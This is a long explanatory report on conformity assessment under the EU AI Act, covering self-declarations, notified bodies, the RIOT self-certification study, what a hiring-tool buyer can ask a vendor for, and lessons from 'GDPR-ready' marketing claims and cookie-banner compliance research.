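After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. This is a self-declaration that makes the provider legally responsible for compliance. It identifies the system and the provider, states that the system conforms with the Act, and names the person who signed it. If the system processes personal data, as hiring software does, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. The provider has to keep the declaration for ten years, update it as needed and give authorities a copy on request.

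The declaration must cite any harmonised standards the provider used. A provider that used none can still sign it, so readers should check the entry on standards early.

The provider then applies the CE mark, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. On hiring software, the mark rests on the provider's own assessment, though buyers may mistake it for an official approval. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number must follow the mark and must also appear in any promotional material that mentions that the system qualifies for CE marking. A buyer of biometric software can check that number against the list of notified bodies that the Commission must publish.

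Before sale, the provider registers itself and the system in an EU database. The entry describes the system's purpose, the information it uses and how it operates, and includes the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. Most entries will be public. Those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers. The entry excludes the technical file, so outsiders will see the provider's declaration but not the evidence behind it.

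A provider must also register a system that falls within a listed use but that it considers exempt for posing no significant risk. Under the July 2026 amendment, the provider must still name the exemption it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons in the database. It must keep a record of its assessment, which authorities can request.

### What authorities can demand afterwards

Since nobody approves most systems before sale, outside scrutiny falls largely to market surveillance authorities, public bodies that police products already on the market. Under Article 74, they can obtain full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to judge conformity and have exhausted the checks possible with the documentation and data.

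National authorities will supervise most hiring vendors. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, is solely responsible for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would supervise a recruitment assistant from a large model developer, while a national authority would supervise a similar product from a company that licenses the model.

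The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority, under rules set by the European Parliament and Council. It can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain the system, or to preserve data and documents. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. They can begin inquiries after a complaint or on their own initiative, before opening a formal investigation.

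It is uncertain how often authorities will use these powers. Member states were late in setting up the authorities, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still compiling a list of those each country had designated. The European Commission says standards help authorities "to know what they need to check", so without a standard, an inspector has to assess the methods in a provider's technical file from first principles.

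### What a notified body does

A notified body examines a system much more closely than internal control requires the provider to. Under Annex VII, it assesses the quality management system and the technical file, and where relevant it has full access to the training, validation and testing data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it runs its own. It can also obtain access to the trained model, including the model's parameters, once other reasonable means of checking have failed.

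If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and periodically audits the provider. The certificate is valid for up to four years for a listed use and up to five for AI in a regulated product. The provider has to report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

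Notified bodies may not design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. But providers choose which notified body to use, and these bodies normally charge for their work, so they have some reason to please the providers. The Act limits shopping around by requiring applicants to declare that they have not made the same application to another notified body, and by requiring a notified body that refuses a certificate to inform the others.

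Like the provider, a notified body has no standards to work from. Its certificate would be an independent judgement that the system meets broadly worded requirements, and another notified body could judge the same system differently. The Act requires notified bodies to coordinate through a common group, which should narrow these differences over time.

### The radio equipment precedent

EU rules on radio equipment, which cover most wireless devices, show how a late standard can push companies towards notified bodies. In 2022, the Commission published cybersecurity requirements for internet-connected radio equipment and some other wireless devices, such as toys and wearables. They were due to apply from August 2024, but the standards were late and the Commission postponed the date to 1 August 2025. It cited the three standards, the EN 18031 series, on 30 January 2025, which left manufacturers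 six months before the requirements applied.

The citation came with restrictions. For instance, the standards gave no presumption of conformity for a device that let its user go without a password. Under Article 17 of the Radio Equipment Directive, a manufacturer may assess itself against these requirements only if it has applied cited standards in full. Before the citation, every manufacturer preparing for the new rules faced having to use a notified body. Afterwards, manufacturers whose products fell under a restriction still did, unless they changed the design.

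Article 43 follows the same logic for biometric systems, and a restricted citation would have a similar effect. Hiring and credit systems are different because no gap in the standards can trigger an outside assessment of them. Radio manufacturers could also turn to existing notified bodies, which biometric providers may lack.

### How many notified bodies are there?

The AI Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of the notified bodies that member states designate, but no reliable total is available for early December 2026. Designation appears to have started slowly. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI-enabled medical devices. Nemko was still working towards designation in November 2025.

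To be designated, a candidate applies to its national authority, which examines its competence and independence and notifies the Commission and the other member states. They then have two months to object, or two weeks if the candidate holds an accreditation certificate.

Lawmakers tried to relieve the shortage by letting notified bodies under existing product laws assess AI in the products those laws cover, if authorities have already checked the bodies' independence and expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A recital to the European Parliament and Council regulation describes the arrangement as lasting 18 months from July 2026. If so, it will end about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, and manufacturers will then need bodies that have completed the full procedure.

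The AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of biometric systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust this work to notified bodies, so it draws on the same pool of assessors.

### A self-certification in practice

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) is a rare detailed account of developers assessing their own high-risk system. The researchers worked on RIOT, an art installation that films a viewer's face and changes the course of a film according to the emotion it detects. The original software was no longer in active development, so they rebuilt its model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

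The researchers used Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire finished before the AI Act was final. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness. Other dimensions carried a similar level of risk, but the researchers did not have time to examine them.

The model sorts faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. The documentation for the first version reported its accuracy, which seemed acceptable. Technical tests then showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% for an even guess among the four emotions. The researchers also found that the training images were mostly of white people and had no labels for race, age or gender, so nobody could have checked the system for fairness. They added images from a third dataset,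 labelled them by demographic group and built a larger model.

| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (1.39 would be an even guess among four emotions) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because Autischer and colleagues tested the two versions on different sets of images. They also count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, which is only partly right. If the confidence and accuracy figures for the improved version come from the same images, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten percentage points, and the model would have gone from underconfident to overconfident.

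Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for white faces, 67% for Asian faces and 62% for African-American faces. The researchers judged these gaps acceptable. Accuracy fell to 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger groups. The researchers did not correct this gap because they could not find more images and older people were not the installation's main audience, but they wrote that it would need fixing before the system could be certified for other uses. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for both dimensions.

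The researchers disclosed all these choices, which makes the paper useful. But they also chose the thresholds their own system had to meet. The paper doesn't explain why 60% accuracy was the minimum, or why a gap of almost eight points between racial groups was acceptable. A company under pressure to launch a product would have the same freedom and more reason to set lenient thresholds.

Autischer and colleagues do not claim that the result amounts to legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity, and completing it does not replace the conformity assessment the Act requires. The developers of such a system would still need a quality management system, a full technical file, monitoring after sale and a declaration of conformity. They would also have to check that the intended use is legal, since the Act bans most emotion recognition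 in workplaces and schools. Because emotion recognition belongs to the biometric category, a commercial provider without cited standards would need a notified body to assess the system.

The most useful finding for hiring tools and other systems under internal control is that technical tests exposed a weakness that was not visible in the documentation. Annex VI requires the provider to examine its documentation. A provider that does only that could, in good faith, miss the same kind of problem if the documentation reports little besides accuracy.

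### Should providers assess themselves?

Lawmakers made self-assessment ("internal control") the general rule, at least for an initial phase, because professional certifiers had limited experience with this kind of risk (Recital 125 of the Act). If every hiring, credit and education system needed an outside assessment by December 2027, the few available assessors would probably have a long queue, and small vendors might wait longest.

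Cost and speed support the same conclusion. A notified body's fees would come on top of the staff costs that the companies interviewed by Kilian and colleagues already expected. AI products also change often, and every substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that a provider planned and documented in advance for a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial. A provider that assesses its own system can repeat the assessment within its normal release cycle, while one that depends on a notified body has to wait for its decision. The provider also knows the system better than a visiting auditor would.

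The company that wants to sell the product also employs the people who decide whether it passes, which creates a conflict of interest. The provider is legally responsible for its declaration, but this gives it a reason to be careful only if it expects an authority to check.

Missing standards make self-assessment even harder to check. A company that assesses itself against a detailed standard can cheat or make mistakes, but an inspector can later compare its work with the standard. Without one, the company's interpretation of the law may go untested for years, and competing vendors could sign identical declarations after applying very different thresholds. A notified body would have to interpret the same vague requirements, but it would see many systems, have no product to sell, and be able to run its own tests.

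Article 43 is hard to defend in principle. Lawmakers treated the absence of standards as a reason to require an outside check of biometric systems, but it doesn't change who checks a system that decides who gets a job interview or a loan. The shortage of assessors is a reasonable explanation for that difference, but it should carry less weight as more notified bodies become available.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented or reduced risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence on how well internal control works until authorities start inspecting the technical files of systems already on sale.

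## What can a vendor truthfully say now, and what should a buyer ask to see?

The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now customers have to check most compliance claims themselves. Suppose that in December 2026 an employer is thinking of buying a CV-ranking tool that its vendor advertises as "EU AI Act compliant". The tool compares each applicant's CV with the job description, scores it out of 100 and shows the recruiter a ranked list.

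### What the advertisement leaves out

The employer can't check the claim until the vendor fills in six details.

| Detail | What the advertisement leaves open | A complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| System and intended use | One feature or the whole product range? | Version 4.2, for ranking applicants for office jobs in Germany and Spain |
| Company's role | Provider, deployer or supplier of a component? | Provider |
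| Articles | Some of the Act or all of it? | Articles 9 to 15 and 17 |
| Date | True when, and under which text of the law? | 1 December 2026, under the Act as amended in July 2026 |
| Criteria | Which standard or test, and what pass mark? | EN 18286 for Article 17, the vendor's own published criteria for the rest |
| Checker | The vendor or someone independent? | The vendor's staff, with an outside firm for the bias tests |

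Leaving out any of these can make a true statement misleading. For example, a company that uses AI responsibly in its own offices may be complying as a deployer, even though the product it sells would not comply.

The advertisement leaves out the details, but it can mean one of three things. First, the vendor may mean only that it is not breaking the law. The main duties for CV-ranking tools do not apply yet, so a competitor that has never tested its product could truthfully say the same, and the claim gives the employer no reason to choose one vendor over the other.

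The vendor may also be predicting that the tool will comply when the duties start. That prediction can be honest and well founded, but it depends on standards that are still drafts and on every change the vendor makes to the product before then. The employer should ask what work remains and when the vendor expects to finish it.

A claim of compliance may also mean that the vendor has met the requirements early and can show how. Only this meaning concerns the product's quality. Because standards are voluntary, the claim can be true without a standard. As Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, a provider may use its own internal specifications if it documents how they connect to the Act's requirements.

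A claim of compliance made before the standards exist rests on the vendor's own interpretation of the law, so the vendor should tell buyers that it set the pass mark itself. If an authority later wants a higher accuracy figure or a different measure, that will not mean the vendor lied.

### Which duties apply to the tool, and when?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists tools that score or rank job applicants for recruiters as an example of high-risk systems, even if the recruiters can override the results. The Commission reasons that the rankings are still a main input to the decision and could lower the ranking of candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. High-risk systems are required to have human review, and having it does not take a system out of the category.

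The tool's duties then look like this:

| Duty | Articles | Applies from | Cited standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | 4 | February 2025, softened in July 2026 | None |
| Avoiding banned practices | 5 | February 2025 | None |
| Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 9–15 | 2 December 2027 | None |
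| Quality management system | 17 | 2 December 2027 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment, declaration, CE mark and registration | 43 and 47–49 | In practice, 2 December 2027 | None |

If the vendor adds a chatbot that questions applicants, it must also make sure they know they are dealing with AI, a duty that has applied since August 2026. A feature that reads emotions from video interviews would fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

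### An advertisement the vendor could defend

A vendor that has done some of the work could replace "EU AI Act compliant" with sentences like these:

- "This tool ranks job applicants, so we treat it as a high-risk AI system and ourselves as its provider."
- "The EU's requirements for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. We plan to complete our conformity assessment by June 2027."
- "Our quality management system follows EN 18286:2026. Our own staff checked this in November 2026."
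- "There is no cited standard for accuracy yet. We compared version 4.2 with the choices of experienced recruiters, and we publish the method, the results and our pass mark."
- "No public authority or notified body has approved this tool."

A vendor that has done nothing could use only the first and last sentences and the start date. Buyers could then see the difference between it and a vendor that has prepared, which the original slogan hides. For a short banner, "Preparing for the EU's 2027 rules: see our test results" is accurate if the results are available.

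### Can the vendor sign a declaration of conformity now?

A vendor that believes it has met every requirement may want to sign the EU declaration of conformity early, but it is unclear whether the Act allows this. According to AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, a compliance software vendor's website, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and declarations are in Section 5, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply yet.

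A practical argument for allowing early declarations is that, in the European Commission's view, a high-risk system must conform when the provider places it on the market. A vendor launching a tool on 2 December 2027 would therefore need to finish its assessment and sign the declaration before the duties begin, and the Act sets no earliest date for doing so.

A vendor that signs the declaration a year ahead would be taking responsibility for requirements that no authority can yet enforce, and would have to keep the declaration up to date through a year of product changes. A buyer can give the document some weight as a signed statement from a named person, but it isn't proof that the tool has been through a procedure the law already required. It would be clearer for the vendor to say, "We voluntarily completed the Annex VI assessment in December 2026."

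Using the CE mark is riskier, because the EU's general rules allow a company to put it only on products for which EU law provides for the mark. While the classification rules are not in force, the AI Act probably gives CV-ranking software no basis for carrying the mark, so the vendor should wait.

### How advertising affects the risk class

Advertising can also affect whether a product is classified as high-risk. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 of the Act defines by the provider's instructions, technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials, and statements".

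Suppose another vendor sells a general office assistant. Its terms of service forbid use in hiring, but its website describes a personnel department that used the assistant to cut 400 CVs to a shortlist of ten. Under the draft guidelines, the exclusion would not be enough, because the vendor's own example promotes the excluded use. The European Commission would also treat a product as high-risk if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. This approach would stop vendors from promoting a use in their marketing while excluding it in their terms, though vendors of general assistants may find it strict, since nearly any capable language model can rank CVs.

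The intended purpose also determines what the vendor has to prove. If the vendor's website promises that the CV-ranking tool gives good results "for every role in every EU country", the vendor needs data and test results that cover those roles and countries. A claim limited to office jobs in Germany and Spain is much easier to support.

Buyers can change the classification too. An employer that sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties that follow, even if the assistant was not high-risk before. The same can happen to a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk tool or substantially modifies it.

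These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission published them as a draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a vendor that departs from it needs to document its reasons well. Anyone relying on the details should check whether the final version has replaced the draft.

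### When a vendor says its product is not high-risk

Some vendors instead claim that the heaviest rules do not cover their product. The buyer should first ask why. The product may fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, in which case the vendor has no exemption to document or register. Or it may be on the list but qualify for an exemption because it does not materially influence decisions.

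To use the exemption, the vendor must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for a later assessment. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work.

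The draft gives several examples from hiring:

| Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Converts CVs to another format or sorts degrees into standard categories | Scores how well each applicant fits the job |
| Writes a job description from skills that a recruiter has listed | Decides which skills the job needs and then writes the description |
| Shows an applicant's employment history unaltered | Rates applicants as "low", "medium" or "high" risk after a background check |

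Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI* lists a tool that checks for inclusive language as not high-risk. The law firm also warns that an exempt tool can still create a risk of discrimination.

The CV-ranking tool could not use the exemption because it evaluates people's suitability for work from their personal data, which is profiling. Calling the score "advisory" would not help, because an evaluation can count as profiling without determining the outcome. Splitting the product into a harmless CV reader and a separate scoring module would not help either, because the Commission would assess connected parts as a single system if together they influence decisions about individuals.

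A buyer can use a product demonstration as a rough check on a vendor's claim that its tool is not high-risk. If the screen shows a score, a ranking or a label such as "good fit" next to an applicant's name, the vendor needs a very good explanation for that claim.

For an exempt product, the buyer should then ask for the vendor's written assessment. The European Commission says this assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls within a listed use, name the condition that exempts it and explain why it does not profile anyone. The law firm Lewis Silkin stresses that the provider must document this reasoning before placing the system on the market. If a vendor needs several weeks to produce its assessment, it may not have written one before the buyer asked.

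The Commission also encourages buyers to look up the exemption in the EU database. This will be a useful check once the high-risk rules apply, but a missing entry in December 2026 proves little. Even once the rules apply, the entry will not give the vendor's reasons for claiming the exemption, and a buyer will see the full assessment only if the vendor agrees to share it.

The threat of enforcement should make vendors more careful. Authorities will be able to review a classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

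### What should the buyer ask to see?

If the vendor accepts that its tool is high-risk, the employer needs evidence about the product it is buying. These are the most useful things to ask for, with the strongest evidence first:

1. **A trial on the employer's own past applications.** The employer sees how the tool performs on the kind of people who apply to it.
2. **Test reports for the version on sale.** They should give the data, measures and pass marks, as well as results for different groups of applicants. Tests by an outside firm are worth more than the vendor's own.
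3. **The technical file, or its main parts.** The sections on risks, training data and human oversight show how the vendor interpreted each article.
4. **The instructions for use.** They should explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail.
5. **Certificates, with the scope of the audit.** Most of these cover how the vendor runs its organisation.
6. **A signed declaration.** It identifies who is responsible but contains little evidence.

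A badge on a website comes last, and is useful mainly as a pointer to one of the other items.

Tests rank above documents because they can reveal faults that nobody wrote down, as researchers found when they assessed the RIOT art installation. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with that assessment, proposes a way to check job-matching systems. It describes two kinds of bias test that a buyer could ask about.

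One test uses historical data. For each skill, the tester records how often it was assigned to men and to women, and flags skills where the shares differ sharply from those in the overall population. For instance, if past data link electrical engineering almost entirely with men, a system trained on them may learn the same link.

The other test is run on the system itself. The tester swaps gendered expressions in interview transcripts, such as pronouns and stereotyped job titles, for their counterparts. If the system then treats the same person differently, it has probably learned a bias. An employer could adapt this test by giving the CV-ranking tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name or gendered wording, and comparing the scores.

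Both tests can miss bias. Swapping names would not show whether the tool marks down career breaks, which women may be more likely to have taken. In a trial on past applications, a tool that agrees perfectly with earlier recruiters may be repeating their prejudices. The employer should also have people review some of the rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores.

The employer may need sensitive personal data to test for bias by ethnicity or disability. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council extended that basis to deployers, who may use the data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards. An employer should therefore take legal advice first.

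Small employers will not get everything on the list. AiActs, which sells a cheaper alternative and so has an interest in a high figure, puts the cost of a legal compliance audit at €10,000 to €50,000 or more. Vendors may also refuse to share technical files that contain trade secrets. A small employer can still insist on a trial, the test reports and the instructions, and a larger one can offer to read those files under a confidentiality agreement.

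### What should go into the contract?

A tool already on the market when the duties start can stay exempt until its design changes significantly. An employer that buys the CV-ranking tool now and expects it to go through a conformity assessment should therefore require the assessment in the contract.

Public buyers can start from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement. The March 2025 version has a full form for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The full form turns the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, logging and human oversight, into contractual obligations for the supplier. A city that used it in December 2026 could hold its supplier to these duties about a year before they apply by law.

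The clauses are voluntary, and private employers can adapt them. They deal only with matters specific to AI, so the main contract still has to cover payment, liability and intellectual property. They also predate the July 2026 amendment and the citation of EN 18286, so buyers should update them.

A clause that merely promises "compliance with the EU AI Act" would repeat the advertisement's faults. For the CV-ranking tool, the employer could ask the vendor to agree to:

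- meet Articles 9 to 15 and 17 by a fixed date, whether or not the Act's transitional rules exempt the tool;
- give notice of any change to the scoring model and repeat the bias tests before releasing it;
- compare the tool with each new harmonised standard within, say, six months of its citation, and report any gaps;
- provide the logs and explanations that the employer needs to answer applicants and authorities;
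- let the employer end the contract without penalty if an authority finds that the tool does not comply.

The vendor may charge more for these promises or refuse some of them. The buyer can learn from its response, because a company that already meets the requirements gives up little by agreeing to meet them by a fixed date.

### What the employer must do in any case

A good contract can entitle the employer to compensation if the vendor's claim is false, but it cannot transfer the employer's own legal duties. According to the European Commission's summary, once the rules apply, an employer using a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, monitor how the tool works and act on any risks or serious incidents. It must also assign human oversight to someone with the skills and authority to do it. Assigning oversight to a recruiter who has thirty seconds per applicant and no power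 to change the ranking would not meet that requirement.

The employer is also responsible for the quality of the information it enters. If its job descriptions demand ten years of unbroken experience, the tool may exclude good applicants even if the vendor has done everything right.

Employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Before using the system on existing employees, for example when they apply for promotion, employers must inform those employees and their representatives. Public employers have further duties, including assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use.

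The employer must already support its staff's understanding of AI, and data protection and equality law already cover its hiring decisions, whatever software it uses. An applicant who suffers discrimination in December 2026 can bring a claim against the employer, and the vendor's "EU AI Act compliant" badge will be little help to the employer's defence.

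## What happened to GDPR-ready claims?

The closest precedent for today's AI Act claims is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became law in 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. Article 42 lets organisations demonstrate compliance with a certificate if data protection authorities have approved its criteria. In May 2018 there were no approved criteria, but vendors had been advertising "GDPR-ready" products for well over a year.

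### What vendors promised

The first seals appeared in 2016. Eckert (2016), in *ePrivacy has certified the first companies as "GDPR ready"*, wrote that the consultancy ePrivacy had adapted its two data protection seals to the GDPR, so that they "already guarantee compliance" with rules due to apply 20 months later. On 12 April 2018, the advertising-data company Sirdata (2018) announced that ePrivacy, an "accredited organisation", had certified its compliance with the GDPR. That accreditation can't have been for official GDPR certificates, because no certification schemes had been approved by then.

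In 2017, Microsoft and then Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that all their cloud services would comply with the GDPR by the May 2018 deadline, according to TechTarget's *AWS promises to be GDPR compliant by May 2018 deadline*. On 26 March 2018, AWS vice president Woolf (2018) announced in *All AWS Services GDPR ready* that "AWS services comply with" the regulation. As evidence, Woolf cited an audit by AWS's own experts and the company's adherence to a code of conduct for cloud providers, which did not receive official approval until 2021.

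On 3 October 2019, AWS changed the main sentence "to clarify" it. Under the same headline, the post now says that the services "can be used in compliance with" the GDPR. The new wording is more accurate because a cloud provider is usually a processor, which handles data on behalf of a customer, and the customer is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. Secure storage does not make it lawful for a customer to keep records it had no right to collect. But the original sentence had stood for 18 months, and trade press articles such as PPC Land's *Amazon all AWS services are GDPR ready* had already repeated it.

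Other vendors claimed that their whole company complied. On 16 May 2018, the analytics firm GoodData (2018) said that "every aspect" of its privacy and security processes met the GDPR's "rigorous guidelines". Arcserve, a backup provider, described itself as "100 percent compliant" because it had joined Privacy Shield, a programme for transferring data from the EU to the United States. It also stated that the US Department of Commerce "guarantees GDPR compliance" for data in Arcserve's private cloud. Companies joined Privacy Shield by certifying themselves, and the programme did not cover the GDPR's other requirements. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020.

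The email company Mailjet had better evidence. *GDPR* (2018), its press release of 6 June, called Mailjet "the first company in the world to be certified". The French body AFNOR Certification had interviewed staff and examined the company's technical measures, but it assessed them against its own private scheme. Mailjet (2018) reissued the news on 28 June with a headline that named the private certificate, "AFAQ Personal Data Protection". The new headline made the claim narrower and easier to check, though Mailjet gave no reason for the change.

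Some sellers of certificates sounded official. In May 2018, the EU Center for GDPR Certification, a private company in Brussels' European Quarter, advertised a seal in *European Center for GDPR Certification Launches First Consumer Privacy Trust Seal* (2018). The company promised to verify that businesses could demonstrate "full compliance" and to audit them every year "in accordance with the law". A consumer could easily have mistaken it for an EU body.

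### What regulators said

Nine months before the GDPR applied, the UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), complained in a blog post of "misinformation and outright scaremongering", some of which "seems commercially driven". The post, *GDPR is an evolution in data protection, not a burdensome revolution* (2017), told businesses that the new law built on rules already 20 years old.

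A year after the GDPR began to apply, the UK still had no approved schemes or accredited certification bodies, according to Ropes & Gray's *UK's ICO invites enquiries from organisations considering developing a GDPR certification scheme* (2019). Around this time, the ICO told companies that existing data protection certificates "may have some value" but that they did not provide "any formal certification" of how an organisation processed personal data.

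Computable, a Belgian technology magazine, reported that a consultant had posted a photograph of a demolition company's managers with a stamp reading "100 percent GDPR compliant". A spokesperson for the authority that supervises the Flemish public sector said such a declaration had no value to it as a regulator, and that compliance is a continuing process that a single audit cannot establish. The consultant replied that the stamp was "of course not a certificate" and that the critics did not understand marketing.

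The regulators also objected to certifying a whole company. The GDPR regulates what an organisation does with personal data, and one company may do this lawfully in one service and unlawfully in another. The ICO gave the example of a bank that has its online banking certified. That certificate would not cover how the bank screens job applicants or buys marketing lists. Information security certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 27001, can cover a large organisation, but they concentrate on policies and procedures.

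Croatia's data protection authority gave similar advice in August 2026. According to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 17 Aug* (2026), a certificate must state what the assessors examined, where the certified process begins and ends, and which version of the product it covers. For example, Europrivacy announced two certificates for the company Optasia, one of which covers data processing for its airtime credit service. GoodData's claim about "every aspect" of its processes would have been too broad for such a certificate.

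### When official certification arrived

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR applies, with no approved certification scheme |
| February 2020 | The ICO opens for proposals |
| 19 August 2021 | The ICO announces the first approved UK criteria |
| 13 May 2022 | Luxembourg adopts its national scheme, GDPR-CARPA |
| October 2022 | Luxembourg accredits a certification body, and Europrivacy becomes the first European seal |

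The first UK certification criteria arrived more than three years after the GDPR began to apply, and they were narrow. ICO's *New certification schemes will "raise the bar" of data protection* (2021) lists one scheme for disposing of IT equipment, one for checking people's ages and one for children's privacy online. Most companies that had called themselves certified in 2018 could not have used any of them. Even with the criteria approved, IT disposal companies still had nobody to certify them, because LexBlog noted after the announcement that the ICO's website listed no certification body for their scheme.

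Luxembourg was the first EU country to accredit a body to issue GDPR certificates. Delev (2022), in *Luxembourg delivers first GDPR accreditation*, reported that the country's authority accredited EY PFS Solutions on 12 October 2022. In *Luxembourg Becomes First Country to Introduce an Official GDPR Certificate*, the compliance software vendor Privasee acknowledged that it had been giving customers its own "GDPR certificate" before the official one existed.

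Also in October 2022, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, approved Europrivacy's criteria, according to Clym's *EDPB approves first European Data Protection Seals*. The GDPR had by then applied for four years and five months. In April 2026, the EDPB extended the Europrivacy seal to companies outside Europe that are subject to the GDPR and approved a version for international data transfers, according to Europrivacy's *Major Change in International Data Transfers* (2026).

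The number of schemes has since grown. The EDPB's public register (in Latvian, *Sertifikācijas mehānismi un datu aizsardzības zīmogi un marķējumi*) had 17 entries in September 2026. Some are valid across the EU and others in a single country, and several are open only to controllers or only to processors. *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority CNIL, includes specialised schemes for cloud services and human resources.

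There appears to be no public total of the certificates companies hold under these schemes. The EDPB's register counts schemes, not certificates. Europrivacy keeps a registry of its certificates, but visitors have to search it by name and get no overall figure. Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) says only that certification bodies delivered "many more" in 2025. Businesses have complained that developing a scheme is slow and complex, and that few companies use certification as a result.

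Private schemes still exist alongside official ones. The ICO's *Certification FAQs*, updated in February 2026, still warns that some companies offer certificates the ICO has not approved, and that these do not give the same assurance. Some private seals have become official schemes, including EuroPriSe, which is older than the GDPR and is now an approved European scheme for processors.

### Consent pop-ups: a claim that researchers could test

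Nobody can now check whether GoodData's processes met the GDPR in May 2018, but anyone can see what a cookie pop-up does by visiting the website. Many websites buy their pop-ups from specialised vendors, whose products are called consent management platforms. These tools emerged in early 2018, according to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), and vendors sold them as a way to comply with the new rules on consent.

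For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues used software to visit the 10,000 most popular UK websites over three days in September 2019, about 16 months after the law began to apply. The software recorded the design and text of pop-ups from five vendors that together had about 58% of the market: QuantCast, OneTrust, TrustArc, Cookiebot and Crownpeak. The researchers collected usable data from 680 sites.

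They then applied three minimum tests drawn from EU law. Visitors had to consent through a clear action, refusing everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and the pop-up could not have pre-ticked optional boxes. Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8%, passed all three. More than half (56.2%) had pre-ticked boxes, and about a third treated actions such as continued browsing as consent. The median site asked for consent on behalf of 315 companies.

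These figures describe websites that had bought a compliance tool, so buying one did not guarantee compliance. They do not show that the tools made compliance worse, because the researchers did not compare the tools with pop-ups that websites had built themselves.

For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries at 25 points between 2018 and 2024, and used software to look for a "reject all" button. Judged only by whether the software found that button, the compliance rate rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The software found only about half of the cookie pop-ups that people found by hand, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

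The improvement came mainly from website owners. Dimova and colleagues found that the consent tools had contributed little and that their vendors responded little when regulators acted. Countries with stronger enforcement and guidance had higher compliance rates. In December 2021, CNIL fined Google and Meta for not offering a "reject" button alongside the "accept" button. Google then changed its banner across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. One of the researchers works for CNIL, which has an interest in showing that enforcement works. A correlation between countries can't prove that it does, though a fine gives website owners a reason to change a setting.

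### Was it the vendor's fault or the customer's?

Website owners can configure consent pop-ups, so they can remove a "reject all" button that the vendor supplied. They have a commercial reason to do so, because more consent means more advertising income. In a small experiment with 40 people, Nouwens and colleagues found that taking the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

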